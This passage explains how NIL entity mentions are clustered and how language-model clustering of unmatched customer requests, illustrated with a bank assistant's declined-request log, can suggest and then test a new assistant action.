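3. It checks how strongly each mention is connected to an attached entry by multiplying the scores along the path between them. If the result is too low for every entry, the mention leaves the group and becomes NIL. NIL mentions that are similar to each other form a new group.

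Suppose mention A matches an entry with a score of 0.9, B resembles A with 0.8, and C resembles B with 0.9. B's connection to the entry is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and C's is 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.75, A is linked to the entry, while B and C form a group for an entity that has no entry.

On the NILK dataset, NASTyLinker had an F1 of 90.4% for mentions with an entry and 43.7% for mentions without one (NIL mentions), which counted as correct only if they were also placed in the right group. A rival method, which gave a group an entry only if at least 70% of its mentions pointed to that entry, reached 54.1% on NIL mentions but 74.2% on the others.

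NASTyLinker grouped 13.4 million mentions with no matching entry (NIL mentions) from Wikipedia's lists and tables into 7.6 million missing entities. Heist and Paulheim checked a sample by hand and found that 71 of 78 NIL groups were correct. However, NIL groups averaged only 1.7 mentions, so many groups must have contained a single mention, which needed no grouping. Groups for existing entries averaged 3.8 mentions, and only 8 of 18 were correct. Most of the incorrect ones were missing some mentions.

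Language models can now design the groups themselves. In *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026), several copies of Claude Opus 4.7 read samples of a collection and propose categories, and another copy merges the proposals. Further copies test the categories on unseen texts and search the collection when a category looks doubtful. A cheaper model then assigns every text to a category or to "none".

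The first draft of categories for BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions, included forgotten, blocked and new PINs, but had none for changing a working PIN. The test revealed this gap, and a search found 40 questions about changing a working PIN. The final category contained 34 of these questions and no others.

The "none" group was less reliable. Of CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope requests, one run put 109 into categories and another put 711. The second run had created categories such as general knowledge and household advice. Requests for household advice share a subject, but no single action would fulfil them all.

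"None" can also contain requests that the system supports. In the run with 109 errors, 96 of the 987 requests labelled "none" had a supported intent. One of them, "how can i unfreeze my bank account", was labelled "none" because the description of the right category covered only customers who asked why their account was frozen.

### From a log to a new action

Suppose the bank's assistant has declined these nine requests:

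| Request | What the customer needs |
|---|---|
| "Cancel the rent payment I set up for Friday" | Cancel a transfer before it leaves |
| "Stop tonight's transfer to Dan" | Cancel a transfer before it leaves |
| "Tomorrow's payment to Mum is wrong, don't send it" | Cancel a transfer before it leaves |
| "Take back the transfer I made this morning" | Recover money already sent |
| "I paid the wrong Amira last week, get it back" | Recover money already sent |
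| "I want my cash back" | Unclear |
| "Change the name on my account" | Change personal details |
| "My card's gone, block it" | Freeze a card (a false rejection) |
| "Book me a hotel in Leeds" | Something the bank does not offer |

The request to block a card does not belong in the log, and the team should find out why the assistant declined it. The first five requests are all about undoing transfers, and a system that groups by subject would probably put them together. But if the bank can stop a transfer only until the money leaves the account, one new action would fulfil just the first three:

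```
{"name": "cancel_scheduled_transfer",
 "description": "Cancels a transfer that has not yet left the account. Cannot recover money already sent.",
 "required parameters": ["transfer"]}
```

Three requests are enough to suggest an action but not to justify building it. The team should search a longer period and count customers rather than requests, because one person may ask five times. It should also check a sample of requests the assistant acted on. If the assistant responded to "Stop tonight's transfer to Dan" by sending Dan more money, that request is a false acceptance and won't be in the log of unmatched requests.

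Customers often ask for several things in one conversation, so the team should separate the requests before counting them. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes a system that split 90,048 support chats into about 148,200 concerns. The system then added 400 to 500 new chats a day and recorded when groups of concerns merged or disappeared.

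A single unmatched request can suggest a need that customers don't have. Löwe and Silcock's system created a category about loyalty rewards for the sentence "I didn't receive the right amount of cash back", though the customer could also have meant that a cash machine paid out too little. A search then found at least 15 similar complaints about cash machines and none about rewards, so the system rewrote the category. If a bank had acted on the first version, it would have built an action that none of these customers wanted.

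The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real need because it is rare. In a collection of forum questions, the same system merged three categories for different blockchain platforms because two seemed too small, although both were real, with 19 and 15 questions. A rare request can still deserve its own action if the customer stands to lose a lot of money.

### Testing again after the list changes

The new action also creates near misses. "Take back the transfer I made this morning" now resembles two supported actions, but neither fulfils it if the money has already left the account. "Hold Friday's payment until Monday" is also a near miss, because cancelling the payment is only part of what the customer wants.

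With five actions instead of four, the assistant can fulfil some requests that used to be unmatched. For example, it can handle "Send Friday's rent to my new landlord instead" by cancelling one transfer and making another. The number of possible sequences of length five also rises from 1,024 to 3,125. The team must therefore recheck every "none" label in its test set, or the assistant will lose marks for correct actions.

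The team should then add near misses for the new action and rerun the whole test, including ordinary requests for the four older actions. The assistant might now respond to "Cancel my card" by cancelling a transfer. The bank also needs to recertify its threshold before the assistant starts cancelling payments.
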